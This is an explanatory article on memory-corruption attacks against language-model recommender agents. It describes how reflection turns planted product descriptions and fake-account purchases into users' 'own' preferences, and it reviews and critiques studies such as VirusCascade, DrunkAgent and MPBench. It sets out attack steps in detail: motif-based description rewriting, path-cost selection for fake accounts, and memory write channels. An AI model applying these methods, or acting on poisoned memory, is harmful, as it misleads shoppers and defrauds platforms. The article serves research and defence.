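# Corrupting the memory of language-model recommender agents

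## How recommender agents keep memory and who can write to it

A recommender system is software that searches a large catalogue for the few items a person seems likely to want, such as the next film on a streaming site or the products at the top of a shop's front page. Most such systems give every user and every item a list of numbers (an embedding), compare the user's list with the item's to get a score, and adjust the numbers when a click or a purchase shows that the score was off. In the past few years, researchers have built another kind, in which a large language model reads prose descriptions of the user and the candidate items and writes out a ranking. A recommender agent is a system of this second kind that also keeps written notes, called its memory, between interactions.

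A recommender agent keeps notes in memory because its language model's parameters stay fixed while it serves customers, so anything it learns about a shopper is lost unless it is written down. The notes therefore provide most of the personalization in its recommendations. They also draw on text and behaviour from people besides the shopper, such as sellers and other customers, some of whom have a financial interest in the ranking. Memory corruption means causing an agent's memory to hold crafted content, or to stop updating, so that later recommendations change. The attacker usually wants the agent to recommend a product they sell (the target item) to more people.

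### AgentCF, the model case

*AgentCF* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes the system that later researchers have attacked in their tests. CF stands for collaborative filtering, the idea that people who bought the same things before will buy the same things again. A language model that reads a shopper's history can guess that someone with a new tent wants a sleeping bag, because the words are related. It can't guess that buyers of one record also tend to buy an unrelated one unless the notes contain that information. AgentCF provides this information by keeping notes on items as well as on people.

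Each shopper gets a user agent, which is a memory plus a set of prompts that ask the model to decide as that shopper would. The user agent's short-term memory is a first-person paragraph on what the shopper currently likes and dislikes. It starts as just a statement that the shopper enjoys CDs, and the prompt limits it to 180 words. The long-term memory is a list of all earlier versions of that paragraph. Each product gets an item agent with only one memory, since a product changes little over time. This memory starts as the product's title and category and grows to include its buyers' tastes, up to a limit of 50 words.

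AgentCF learns by replaying real purchase histories in order. At each step the program shows the user agent two items, one that the shopper bought and one that the shopper did not, and the agent picks one and explains why. Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the choice hard by favouring popular products when drawing the unbought item and by listing that item first, because language models lean towards famous items and towards whatever comes first. The program then checks the pick against the purchase record. If the pick was wrong, the model reads the shopper's paragraph, both item descriptions and the mistaken explanation, then rewrites the shopper's paragraph and the description of the bought item. The description of the unbought item stays the same, because the model tended to keep adding complaints about items that other shoppers might like. The program allows at most two rounds of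 this per purchase. A correct pick also leads to an update, but without the search for an error.

In this step, called reflection, the model compares its prediction with what the user did and rewrites memory accordingly. Afterward, around 95% of user agents chose correctly. They were tested on the same pair of items that the model had just read a correction about, so the result shows that the rewritten memory affects the agents' choices, but it is much weaker evidence that they can predict the next purchase.

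Item descriptions connect one shopper to another. When a purchase rewrites a CD's description to mention fans of loud guitars, the agent of the next shopper who considers that CD reads those words and may carry some of them into its own paragraph. To test how far this spreads, Zhang and colleagues gave one user agent an unusual preference that does not arise in normal running, let the agents interact, and then asked every user agent whether it shared the preference. More and more agents with similar purchases did, and the share fell with distance from the source. They present this as the system working properly, and it is, because collaborative filtering depends on this spread. The same spread means that a planted sentence can turn up in the notes of people who never dealt with whoever planted it.

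AgentCF's paragraph about the shopper is an example of user-profile memory, which stores statements about what a user likes, dislikes or has asked for. Other agents fill a profile directly from conversation, for example when a customer mentions that wool makes her itch. Some agents also have experience memory, which stores records of past tasks that the agent retrieves as examples for new ones. AgentCF lacks this. An agent that once found a good present for a runner on a small budget might keep the request, the steps it took and the result, and look them up when someone asks for a present for a cyclist. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a study of general-purpose assistants, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) classify user profiles as "factual" memory and add procedural memory, meaning saved instructions that the agent loads and follows step by step. They rate procedural memory the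 most damaging place for a false entry because it directly steers what the agent does.

### The rule for reading and the rule for writing

Two short formulas cover most of what these systems do. They come from Hao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Virus Cascade*, whose own attack plants evidence that reflection rewrites as a user's own preference. The ranking rule is

$$R_{u,t} = f_{\text{LLM}}\big(M_u^t;\ \{M_c^t : c \in C_{u,t}\};\ \Omega_{u,t}\big)$$

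Here $u$ is a user and $t$ is the interaction step. $M_u^t$ is the user's short-term and long-term memory at step $t$. $C_{u,t}$ is the set of candidate items to rank, and $M_c^t$ is the memory of one candidate $c$, so the middle term contains all the candidate descriptions. $\Omega_{u,t}$ is optional context, such as the user's purchase history. $f_{\text{LLM}}$ is the language model together with its ranking prompt, and $R_{u,t}$ is the ordered list it returns. The system produces no scores, so an item's position in the list is the only measure of how much the system favours it.

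The formula separates the inputs with semicolons, but in practice the program joins them into one long text, so the ranker receives a seller's description and a platform's instruction together. Dash and colleagues count this among the basic weaknesses of agent memory, because a language model takes in a single sequence of text with no structural boundary between instructions and data, and it cannot reliably tell which source a sentence came from.

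The writing rule is

$$\Phi_{\text{ref}}:\quad \big(F_{u,i,t};\ M_i^t;\ M_u^t\big)\ \longmapsto\ \big(M_i^{t+1};\ M_u^{t+1}\big)$$

Here $i$ is the item the user has just interacted with, and $M_i^t$ is its memory. The feedback $F_{u,i,t}$ consists of whether the agent's pick matched the real record and the agent's explanation for the pick. Reflection, $\Phi_{\text{ref}}$, is another call to the language model under a fixed prompt. The arrow points to its output, the item's and user's memories for the next step. Hao and colleagues also write each update as old memory plus a change, $M_u^{t+1} = M_u^t \oplus \Delta M_u^t$, and likewise for the item. The sign $\oplus$ stands for rewriting or appending prose, so the result can be shorter than the inputs and omit some of their sentences. Simpler systems keep a fixed profile for each item and update only the user's memory.

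Together, the rules form a loop, because $f_{\text{LLM}}$ and $\Phi_{\text{ref}}$ both read whatever $\Phi_{\text{ref}}$ wrote at the previous step.

AgentCF in its basic form reads rather little of what it stores. It ranks from the user's short-term paragraph $M_u^s$ and the candidates' descriptions, and leaves long-term memory on the shelf. Zhang and colleagues also defined two richer versions, which Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Get the Agents Drunk*, later named AgentRAG and AgentSEQ:

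$$\text{AgentRAG:}\quad R = f_{\text{LLM}}\big(M_u^r;\ M_u^s;\ \{M_c : c \in C\}\big)$$

$$\text{AgentSEQ:}\quad R = f_{\text{LLM}}\big(M_u^s;\ \{M_j : j \in H\};\ \{M_c : c \in C\}\big)$$

AgentRAG adds $M_u^r$, the passages of the user's long-term memory that a search finds relevant. (RAG is short for retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches stored text and puts it into the prompt.) The search terms are the memories of the candidates, the set $C$, so a seller's wording helps decide which of the shopper's old preferences reach the ranker. AgentSEQ adds the memory of every item $j$ in $H$, the list of items the shopper has interacted with. A false description of a past purchase can therefore affect how the agent ranks every current candidate, including other sellers' products.

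The two studies that attacked all three versions reached different conclusions about whether reading more makes an agent easier to mislead. Yang and colleagues judged AgentRAG the most robust and credited its retrieval step. Hao and colleagues got their target item into more users' lists on AgentRAG than on either of the others, and argued that richer context gives planted evidence more places to enter. The studies used different attacks, candidate lists and underlying models, any of which may explain the disagreement.

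### A harmless purchase, step by step

Suppose the short-term memory for a shopper named Ines is one sentence: "I enjoy crime novels, the faster the better." She has just bought *The Salt Ledger*, whose memory holds only its title and the category "historical crime". The program pairs it with *Night Precinct*, a popular police thriller she did not buy, and lists the thriller first. The user agent picks *Night Precinct* and explains that the pace suits her.

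The record contradicts this, so reflection runs. The model rewrites Ines's paragraph to read "I enjoy crime novels with a historical setting and a plot that takes its time. I am less keen on police thrillers that run on pace alone." Her old sentence moves to long-term memory. The model also rewrites the memory of *The Salt Ledger* to read "a historical crime novel for readers who like period detail and a slow-building plot", and leaves the memory of *Night Precinct* unchanged.

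Now the agent has to rank three other books: *Dead Lines* (a city thriller), *The Tide Warden* (a mystery in an eighteenth-century port) and *Bread at Home* (a cookbook). With the old paragraph, it ranked them in that order. The new paragraph moves *The Tide Warden* to first place and *Dead Lines* to second, although the model's parameters are unchanged.

The system observed only that Ines bought a book. She may have liked the cover, or needed a present for her father. The remark about slow plots came from the language model, whose task at this point is to supply a reason that the purchase record does not contain. It drew on the only texts it was given: Ines's old paragraph, the agent's mistaken explanation, and the two item descriptions. If the publisher had described *The Salt Ledger* as the choice of readers who value authentic craftsmanship, a taste for authentic craftsmanship could well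 have ended up in Ines's profile, written in the first person like everything else the system has stored about her. It would then count in favour of any other book described the same way, and the next customer to consider *The Salt Ledger* would encounter the claim too.

### How researchers score a ranking

Attack studies need a number for "the item shows up more often", and they mostly use the hit ratio. For an item $i$ and a set of users $U$,

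$$\text{HR@}K = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{I}\,[\,i \text{ is among the top } K \text{ of } R_u\,]$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. It is simply the share of users who find the item in their first $K$ places. The catch is which item. If $i$ is the thing each user really chose next, HR@K measures how good the recommender is. If $i$ is the attacker's target, HR@K measures how well the attack worked, and a high value is bad news. Yang and colleagues report it in the attacker's sense. Hao and colleagues keep the two apart by name: H@K is for the user's real choice, and the exposure rate, E@K, is the share of benign users who see the target item in their top $K$ once the attacker has stopped acting. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs E@K to rise while H@K stays put, because the platform watches the second and may never compute the first.

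NDCG@K (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also depends on how high the item ranks. When only one item per user counts, each user contributes $1/\log_2(r+1)$ if the item is at position $r \le K$, and 0 otherwise. The score is the average over users. First place contributes 1, second place 0.63 and third place 0.5. If Ines goes on to buy *The Tide Warden*, the reflection above raised her contribution from 0.63 to 1.

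These numbers mean little without the length of the list. Yang and colleagues rank ten candidates, so random order would put the target first for 10% of users and in the top three for 30%. Hao and colleagues rank a hundred, so random order would give an E@20 of about 0.20. In both set-ups, the target is also already among the candidates. A large shop has to cut millions of products to a short list before any language model reads them, and an attack on the ranker does nothing for a product that isn't on that list.

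AgentCF itself also scores only modestly above a random order. On a sample of 100 shoppers and 269 CDs, Zhang and colleagues report an NDCG@10 of 0.533 over lists of ten, where a random order would give 0.454. Prompting the model with the raw purchase history and no memory gave 0.495. SASRec, a conventional neural recommender, reached 0.793 when trained on the full data of more than 90,000 users. The richer versions of AgentCF changed little on that sample, scoring 0.541 with retrieval and 0.520 with the purchase sequence. Switching off the updates to item memory lowered the score by 0.02. A designer might well accept this small loss, because updatable item memory is the channel through which text spreads from shopper to shopper. The evidence is thin, though: one small sample per setting, an average of seven interactions per user, and 2023 models, chosen partly because every agent decision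 requires an API call.

### What different attackers can reach

An attacker is most powerful with direct write access to the memory store. An insider has this access, and so might whoever supplies a ready-made database that the agent loads. Dash and colleagues say that AgentPoison, an attack that plants poisoned records in experience memory, assumes such access, and they object that this assumption fits few real deployments.

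A merchant can write to an item agent's memory without breaking into the system, because shops ask sellers to write their own product descriptions, and the description is the first text that memory holds. In DrunkAgent, an attack by Yang and colleagues, the attacker can change only these descriptions and words them to stop an item's memory from updating. Yang and colleagues chose descriptions over titles because titles are short and every shopper sees them, so even a small change stands out. In AgentCF, Zhang and colleagues had the model treat an item's existing description as a digest of other users' evaluations and keep what is valuable in it. This helps the merchant, because a new product's existing description is whatever the seller wrote.

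In the threat model of Hao and colleagues, the attacker can edit the target item's description and run a few fake accounts. The item's title, category and tags stay fixed, and the platform's normal content review applies. The fake accounts number at most 5% of the genuine users in the default setting, and each makes no more than six clicks, purchases or ratings and posts no reviews. The system gives each fake account a memory and updates it exactly as it would a real customer's, but the attacker cannot read any memories, including those of the fake accounts. When a fake account buys the target item, it triggers reflection, in which the model explains why somebody wanted the item.

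In the classic fake-rating attack, also known as shilling, the attacker creates users who rate the target highly along with some popular items. The recommender then adjusts its embeddings to fit all the ratings, including the false ones, and the target's embedding moves towards those of the popular items. This changes shared numerical parameters, and Hao and colleagues note that the fitting procedure dilutes the change among everyone else's data. AgentCF has no such parameters, so an attacker has to influence it through text, and a sentence that survives reflection keeps its full meaning. Older attacks gain nothing from this because a bare list of ratings gives the model little to write about.

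Some agents use one experience memory to answer questions from many customers. An attacker can then be an ordinary customer, because the agent saves its work on one customer's questions as examples for answering other customers. MINJA assumes this setup and writes to the memory only through queries.

Finally, an attacker can reach an agent's memory through the pages, emails, posts and documents the agent reads while working. The attacker writes something where the agent is likely to look and waits. This route requires the least access and knowledge. Dash and colleagues assume an attacker who does not know which model the agent uses, cannot see what it has stored, cannot pose as the user, and relies only on public documentation.

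### Four ways into long-term memory

An attacker who can place text where an agent will read it may still fail to get that text into the agent's lasting memory. Dash and colleagues studied what leads current assistants to save something and identified four channels for writing to memory. They then built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases, and ran it on two general-purpose agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. Each case hides an instruction in material the agent handles during a task. A language model then judges whether the agent's memory store contains that instruction or a paraphrase of it.

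| Write channel | What sets off the write | What settles the wording | Written, OpenClaw | Written, Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that orders the agent to remember something | The text itself | 18% and 68% | 43% and 76% |
| System-prompt policy | Any content met under a standing order to save what seems relevant | The model's judgement | 8% and 32% | 65% and 73% |
| Compaction | The context window fills up, or the session ends | The model's summary | 45% | 85% |
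| Experience to procedure | The agent finishes a task that looks reusable | The model's judgement | No such channel | 58% |

Where a cell has two figures, Dash and colleagues tested two types of attack on that channel. The low figures for OpenClaw under the system-prompt policy are for payloads phrased as plain facts or as records of earlier successes, without commands. Hermes saves far more freely, and it saved such payloads nearly as often as open commands. Both agents ran on the same model, so the gap comes from how they handle memory. For email, Slack and web browsing, the benchmark gave the agent the payload in a block labelled as outside data, which is tidier than how a hostile web page would arrive.

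MPBench contains no recommender, and its threat model leaves out memory that several users share, but its channels still apply fairly well. AgentCF's reflection is closest to the system-prompt policy, since a fixed prompt asks for the update and the model chooses the words. It differs in that the model cannot decide that an interaction is not worth recording, which favours the attacker. The compaction channel is likely to appear once anyone scales the design up. Zhang and colleagues could keep long-term memory as a plain list because their users had about seven purchases each, and for histories of hundreds or thousands they suggest that a language model summarise the past. Dash and colleagues found that such summaries keep claims repeated across several inputs, because repetition makes them look important.

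### Written, retrieved, acted on

A false entry changes a recommendation only if the agent writes it to memory, later retrieves it, and then lets it affect the ranking. If each step has some chance of success given the one before, the chances multiply:

$$P = p_{\text{write}} \times p_{\text{retrieve}} \times p_{\text{act}}$$

If the values were, for illustration, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, their product would be 0.12, or about one success in eight attempts. An attacker who made twenty posts would still have a 92% chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.88^{20}$) if the attempts were independent. They would not be fully independent, because a model that ignores one post will probably ignore its near-copies.

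The calculation is different for a merchant whose product is listed in AgentCF. The product description goes into the item's memory at listing, so $p_{\text{write}}$ is close to 1. The ranking rule reads the memory of every candidate, so $p_{\text{retrieve}}$ is 1 whenever the product is up for ranking. The attack's chance of success with each such shopper is therefore about $p_{\text{act}}$, which is 0.4 in the invented numbers. But each later purchase lets reflection rewrite the description within its 50-word limit, which can remove the crafted wording. If that wording had a 90% chance of surviving each rewrite, it would have a 35% chance of surviving ten, and the overall figure would fall from 0.40 to 0.14. An attacker can try to stop the rewrites, as DrunkAgent does, or choose wording that reflection is likely to keep, as VirusCascade does.

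In MPBench, Dash and colleagues report the share of payloads written to memory and how often a written payload shaped the agent's response to a related request in a later session. The second rate, which covers retrieval and action together, averaged 17% for OpenClaw and 65% for Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging gives an end-to-end success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and about 43% on Hermes. Much of the difference comes from how the agents read memory. Hermes puts its stored memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw consults memory only when it decides to run a search. AgentCF is similar to Hermes in this respect, since the shopper's paragraph and all the candidates' descriptions go into every ranking.

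In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) test five memory systems on 155 sequences of tasks. They place a single poisoned tool result in one session, then separately measure whether the memory system stored it, in how many later sessions the system retrieved it, and on what share of later tasks the agent did what the attacker wanted. They also distinguish persistence, where the agent retrieves the original poisoned entry, from propagation, where it retrieves later entries that it wrote under the influence of the first. All five systems could be poisoned, but the effects differed widely.

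The headline figures in the recommender studies, HR@K or E@K for the target item, reflect only where the item ended up in the list. A low figure can mean that reflection discarded the crafted text, which shows some resistance to memory corruption. It can also mean that the text stayed in memory but did not raise the item's rank enough, in which case a better-written description could still succeed. Measuring separately whether the text stays in memory and whether it affects the ranking would distinguish these cases.

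## Evidence that reflection rewrites as a user's own preference

VirusCascade, the attack that Hao and colleagues will present at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in March 2027, relies on memory updates, whereas DrunkAgent is designed to stop an item's memory from updating. The VirusCascade attacker, who cannot see the agents' memories, rewrites one product description to supply a believable reason to buy, then has a few fake accounts click on or buy the product. Each purchase triggers reflection, and the language model writes the reason into memory as if a customer already held it.

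### How a purchase turns into a taste

Hao and colleagues call this step reflection laundering because reflection turns outside manipulation into a preference that the system treats as legitimate. A seller's claim or a stranger's purchase has a visible origin when reflection processes it, but the resulting sentence about the user's taste does not record who supplied the idea, so no later step can discount it.

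In AgentCF's worked example, Zhang and colleagues' reflection prompt presents the agent's wrong pick as a sign that the user's preferences have changed, and asks the model for an updated statement of them. A purchase that a seller paid for leads to the same prompt as any other. A second prompt, for the item agent, says that the product's description may have misled the shopper and asks for a revision. As with Ines and *The Salt Ledger*, the model has to come up with a taste that explains the purchase, and it can take one from the product's description.

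Suppose a small publisher wants to sell *Low Water*, an invented mystery that hardly anyone has bought. Its new description emphasises the old harbour setting and the unhurried plot, because readers praise these qualities in bestsellers. Five fake accounts each buy one or two bestsellers and then *Low Water*. Reflection writes into each account's profile that its owner likes harbours and unhurried plots. These profiles harm nobody, since no real person reads a fake account's recommendations, but reflection also writes into the memory of *Low Water* that the book suits readers with those tastes. Every later shopper's agent reads that memory when ranking the book. Ines, whose profile already mentions historical settings and slow plots, is a close match. If she buys the book, reflection may add harbours to her profile, which will count in favour of the next book set in a port.

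A similar thing happens outside recommender systems. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that summaries of hostile conversations could pass a toxicity detector and still make the agents that read them more toxic than agents that read summaries of neutral conversations.

### Writing the description

The attacker cannot see who bought what, so they cannot directly find out which tastes are widespread. VirusCascade uses popular products as a stand-in because best-seller lists are public. Hao and colleagues call these products anchor items and used the ten most popular items in the data in their tests.

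First, the attacker privately uses a general-purpose model (GPT-4o by default) to read the anchors' public descriptions and list the reasons people buy them, such as comfort, durability or suitability for everyday use. Hao and colleagues call these preference motifs. The attacker keeps six that it could plausibly claim for the target item.

AgentCF has a similar but legitimate feature. Zhang and colleagues had the agents of new products converse with the agents of popular ones, to give each new product an estimate of who might like it. The new products then ranked higher, to some extent even when the popular product was of a different kind. VirusCascade's attacker manually borrows from popular products to promote a target.

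Next, the same private model writes one set of drafts from the original description alone and another from the original description plus the motifs. The plain drafts show what an ordinary rewrite looks like, which makes an odd motif draft easier to spot, and they also serve as a fallback. All the drafts are written in the voice of a product reviewer and are at most 50 words long, AgentCF's limit for an item's memory. Under the threat model, the attacker can't post reviews, so this review-like text goes in the description field. The reviewer's voice probably helps, because AgentCF's prompts already treat an item's description as a digest of buyers' opinions, and Zhang and colleagues found that user agents grew more inclined to buy after reading favourable reviews.

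The attacker then picks one draft:

$$\widehat{P} = \arg\max_{P \,\in\, Q_{\text{base}} \cup Q_{\text{motif}}} \big[\, s_{\text{motif}}(P, Z);\ d_{\text{prof}}(P, P_0);\ r_{\text{nat}}(P) \,\big]$$

$Q_{\text{base}}$ and $Q_{\text{motif}}$ are the two sets of drafts, $Z$ is the set of chosen motifs and $P_0$ is the original description. The coverage score $s_{\text{motif}}$ measures how well a draft expresses the motifs, and the fidelity score $d_{\text{prof}}$ measures how far the draft departs from the original. The naturalness score $r_{\text{nat}}$ penalises stilted or overly promotional text, and Hao and colleagues estimate it from perplexity and simple checks for repetition. The formula cannot quite be applied as printed, because it gives no weights for trading one score against another and it maximises the scores even though $d_{\text{prof}}$ has to count against a draft.

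A final light edit removes repetition and any wording a moderator might notice. In a human test, readers rated the finished texts nearly as consistent with the facts as the originals. A seller who only rewrote texts this way would be doing ordinary marketing and would be hard to accuse of anything, but adding fake purchases makes it fraud.

### Choosing what the fake accounts buy

Each fake account needs a purchase history that ends with the target item. Five accounts for 100 genuine users, limited to six interactions each, come to no more than 30 clicks, purchases or ratings in the whole campaign. An account that bought only the target would look suspicious and would give reflection little to connect the item with. VirusCascade therefore walks each account from popular items to the target, and puts a cost $c$ on every step from one item to the next:

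$$c = \alpha\, d_{\text{sem}} + (1-\alpha)\, d_{\text{beh}}$$

Here $d_{\text{sem}}$ is the distance in meaning between the two items' public descriptions, categories or tags. $d_{\text{beh}}$ measures how odd it would be for a real shopper to go from the first item to the second, which the attacker can estimate by asking a language model. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and Hao and colleagues set it to 0.9. The attacker takes the path whose steps have the lowest total cost.

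Take *Low Water* again, and say an account starts from a bestselling crime novel. It can go straight to *Low Water* or stop at a popular history of seafaring on the way. These distances are made up:

| Step | $d_{\text{sem}}$ | $d_{\text{beh}}$ | Cost at α = 0.9 | Cost at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime bestseller → *Low Water* | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Crime bestseller → seafaring history | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
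| Seafaring history → *Low Water* | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

At α = 0.9, the detour totals 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45, less than the direct step's 0.49, because the seafaring history resembles both of the other books and resemblance is nearly all that counts. At α = 0.1, the detour totals 0.85 and the direct step 0.41, because few people go from a history book to an unknown mystery.

Every step adds to the total, so the rule tends to select short paths. Applied literally, it would also give all five accounts the same path. Hao and colleagues allow several path lengths so that the accounts take different routes, which makes them harder to spot as a group and exposes them to more items.

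The attack's success varies a good deal with α, the weight given to text similarity. On CDs and Vinyl, the exposure rate E@20 on AgentCF rose from 0.192 at α = 0.1 to 0.375 at 0.7, and stayed there at 0.9. On AgentRAG it rose from 0.364 at 0.1 to 0.545 at 0.9. Because the attack works best at α = 0.9, its "behavioural" half also depends mostly on what descriptions contain. The researchers found this setting by measuring exposure among genuine users, which an attacker cannot observe.

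Because the target is purchased last, a single pass through an account's history lets the paths carry the tastes of the popular items' buyers into the target's memory, but not information about the target into the popular items' memories. That could happen later if the system replays the account's history or if genuine shoppers buy both the target and the popular items.

### Planting phrases to see whether they last

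Before building the attack, Hao and colleagues tested whether a claim stays in memory. They ran AgentCF on CDs and Vinyl with 100 genuine users and one made-up user, whose starting memory they seeded with four phrases that rarely occur in the data. One was the title of a CD in the made-up user's history, and the others were praise like "emotionally charged". They removed the made-up user after the first round of interaction and reflection, then ran four more rounds with only genuine users. As a control, they ran the system without the made-up user. They repeated the experiment ten times.

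Hao and colleagues counted a genuine user as having admitted the probe once the user's short-term paragraph contained any of the four phrases. They then looked at the same user's paragraph in each of the next four rounds.

| Rounds since the phrase first appeared | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users observed (average per run) | 30 | 29 | 18 | 2 |
| Paragraph contains a rare phrase | 78.0% | 81.7% | 79.3% | 81.6% |
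| Model has added new reasoning to it | 3.3% | 3.4% | 16.7% | 6.3% |
| Paragraph contains a phrase, in a repeat with common phrases | 72.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% | 76.4% |

In the control run, the rare phrases turned up in 2% of users' memories and the common ones in 15%.

The headline figures of about 80% and 2% are not directly comparable, because the 80% covers only users who already had a phrase and the 2% covers all users in the control run. A fairer control would count how many of the few control users who happened to produce such a phrase still had it later, since a person whose profile praises emotional music once will probably go on doing so. Hao and colleagues do not report that number. They do make a fair comparison for the fifth round, by which point 38% of all genuine users had admitted a phrase at some point, against 2% in the control, so the planted text clearly spread. The fourth-round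 figure rests on about two users per run and is very weak evidence.

The reuse rate also stays flat, which is odd. If each rewrite had a 22% chance of losing the phrase for good, 78% of users would have it after one round and only 37% after four ($0.78^4$). One explanation is that some users lose the phrase and pick it up again from item memories. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in its own experiments on AgentCF. It compares the spread of planted content to an infection that confers no immunity, because ordinary interactions clear it from some user agents, which can then catch it again. The groups also differ from column to column, since only users who admitted the phrase early can be followed for long. The 80% figure is the share of users with the phrase at a given moment,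 and many users may be losing and regaining it.

Hao and colleagues emphasize the third row. They argue that a model that extends a claim with its own reasons has accepted it, and that further genuine purchases will then dilute it less easily. This is the strong sense of laundering, and it was uncommon. In a typical run, GPT-4o-mini judged that it had occurred for one user at the first lag, one at the second and three at the third. Usually the model just carried the phrase over. Hao and colleagues call this active regeneration because AgentCF rewrites the whole paragraph every round, but the model sees the old paragraph when it writes the new one and can simply copy the phrase.

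This probe differs most from the attack in its starting point. The researchers wrote the phrases directly into a user's memory, which they acknowledge VirusCascade's attacker cannot do. The probe is therefore evidence about what happens to a claim once it is in one user's memory, not about whether a product description can put it there.

In the same experiment, Hao and colleagues tracked how the claim spread between agents. Of the 100 genuine users, 12 had an item in common with the made-up user, 25 were one step further away, and 63 were further still. By the end, 33.6% of the nearest group, 25.8% of the middle group and 6.7% of the rest had profile language that matched the planted claim, and users connected through popular items were overrepresented among them. When the made-up user had the same purchases but no claim, nobody's profile picked up the claim, so shared purchases alone do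 not explain the result. Weighted by group size, the adoption figures come to about 15 users in 100, well short of the 38 who had a phrase at some point, and Hao and colleagues do not explain the difference. They measured the effect on recommendations as the average change in an item's rank compared with the control run. It was 0.397 for the nearest group and 0.123 for the furthest, against 0.003 or less without the claim. If the unit is one place in the list, as the definition suggests, even the nearest users' lists hardly moved.

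### How far the target item rose

Hao and colleagues tested the attack on three systems (AgentCF, AgentSEQ and AgentRAG) and two main datasets of Amazon reviews, which makes six settings. Each has 100 genuine users, lists of 100 candidates, and a target drawn from items that few people buy. GPT-4o-mini ran all the agents. They compared VirusCascade with ten other attacks under the same limits: three that only add fake purchases, six that only alter the description, and DrunkAgent.

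VirusCascade's E@20 averaged 0.384 over the six settings, so about 38% of genuine users saw the target in their top 20. The best rival in each setting averaged 0.199. This comparison favors the rivals, since the best one can be a different attack each time and Hao and colleagues picked it after seeing the results. VirusCascade came first in all six settings and scored highest on AgentRAG with CDs and Vinyl (0.545, against 0.380 for DrunkAgent).

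The rivals' average is less impressive than it sounds, because a random order would give 0.20. The best of ten attacks did no better than chance. Most of them probably started well below it, since a language model tends to rank obscure items low, and on CDs and Vinyl several left the target in the top 20 for only 1 or 2% of users. This can't be confirmed because Hao and colleagues' table has a blank where the target's exposure without any attack should be. That is the most important number missing from the paper, since the attack is supposed to raise exposure. Without it, VirusCascade can be compared with other attacks and with chance, but not with doing nothing.

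Averaged over the same six settings, the target reached the top ten for only 11.6% of users, compared with 10% under a random order. So VirusCascade mostly moved an item from near the bottom of the list to places 11 to 20. The difference would be noticeable in a shop that shows 20 products, but might not be in one that shows five.

The samples are also small. With 100 users, an exposure of 0.30 has a 95% margin of roughly nine points either way, and Hao and colleagues report no intervals for these results. The gaps on CDs and Vinyl are mostly far too wide for that margin to matter (0.465 against 0.071 on AgentSEQ, for example), but those on Movies and TV are not. On AgentSEQ, VirusCascade scored 0.300 there, and fake accounts that bought random items before the target scored 0.270.

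Two more datasets in an appendix show the same ordering, but the scores are very different. On Automotive, VirusCascade averaged 0.39 across the three systems, against 0.32 for the best rivals. On Musical Instruments, it averaged 0.81 against 0.57, and the target reached the top ten for more than half of users. Some of the difference in scores must come from the targets, because some obscure items are easier to push than others.

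### Text against paths

Hao and colleagues tested the two parts of the attack separately. One version kept the designed purchase paths but used the original description, and the other kept the new description but used random interactions. They conclude that in most configurations, removing the paths weakens the attack more than removing the new description does, and they call the paths the backbone of the attack's spread.

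Their results don't support this. Removing the text lowers E@20 more than removing the paths does in all three systems on CDs and Vinyl, but the reverse is true in all three on Movies and TV. For E@10, removing the text has the larger effect in two settings, removing the paths does in three, and one is a tie. Removing the paths therefore has the larger effect in six of the twelve cases. On average, E@20 falls by 0.24 without the text and 0.27 without the paths.

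RandAttack, one of the ten rival attacks, adds a useful fourth case to the comparison. It has the same number of fake accounts buy random items and then the target, and it leaves the description unchanged, so it uses neither the new text nor the designed paths.

| Setting (E@20) | New text, designed paths | Old text, designed paths | New text, random interactions | Old text, random purchases (RandAttack) |
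|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDs and Vinyl, AgentCF | 0.374 | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.071 |
| CDs and Vinyl, AgentSEQ | 0.465 | 0.071 | 0.202 | 0.071 |
| CDs and Vinyl, AgentRAG | 0.545 | 0.101 | 0.141 | 0.111 |
| Movies and TV, AgentCF | 0.240 | 0.170 | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| Movies and TV, AgentSEQ | 0.300 | 0.230 | 0.040 | 0.270 |
| Movies and TV, AgentRAG | 0.380 | 0.220 | 0.110 | 0.230 |
| Average | 0.384 | 0.144 | 0.117 | 0.146 |

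With the old description, the designed paths did no better than random purchases. The new description with random interactions did slightly worse on average than no new description. Only the combination of the new description and the designed paths worked, and it did much better than the separate results would suggest. This fits the account of laundering, since reflection needs both a purchase to explain and a description that supplies the explanation.

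The Movies and TV rows in the third column are strange, though. The new text with random interactions averaged 0.08 there, well below the 0.21 that RandAttack got with the old text, and it is hard to see why a description full of popular appeals would push an item down that far. The random interactions in this variant may not have included the target, a possibility that Hao and colleagues' description leaves open. If so, the fake accounts never triggered reflection on the target, and the column overstates how much the choice of path matters, because the variant removes the purchase as well as the path.

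### What the memories contained

All of these figures are positions in a list. None of Hao and colleagues' seven appendices reports what any user's or item's memory contained after VirusCascade had run. The appendix on memory covers only the seeded phrases. The others describe the rival attacks and the prompts, or measure exposure again under other architectures, larger populations, longer runs, further datasets and defences. The direct evidence that claims last and spread therefore comes from phrases the researchers put into memory themselves, while laundering by the attack is inferred from the rankings.

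At least two other mechanisms could produce the same rankings. The ranking model reads every candidate's description, so a well-written one can persuade it without reflection. The new text performed poorly on its own, which suggests that persuasion isn't the full explanation, subject to the reservation about the missing purchases. The other possibility is that reflection does make the claim look genuine, but only in the target's own memory. The ranker would then prefer the target for everyone, while genuine users' profiles would remain uncorrupted and nothing would have spread from user to user.

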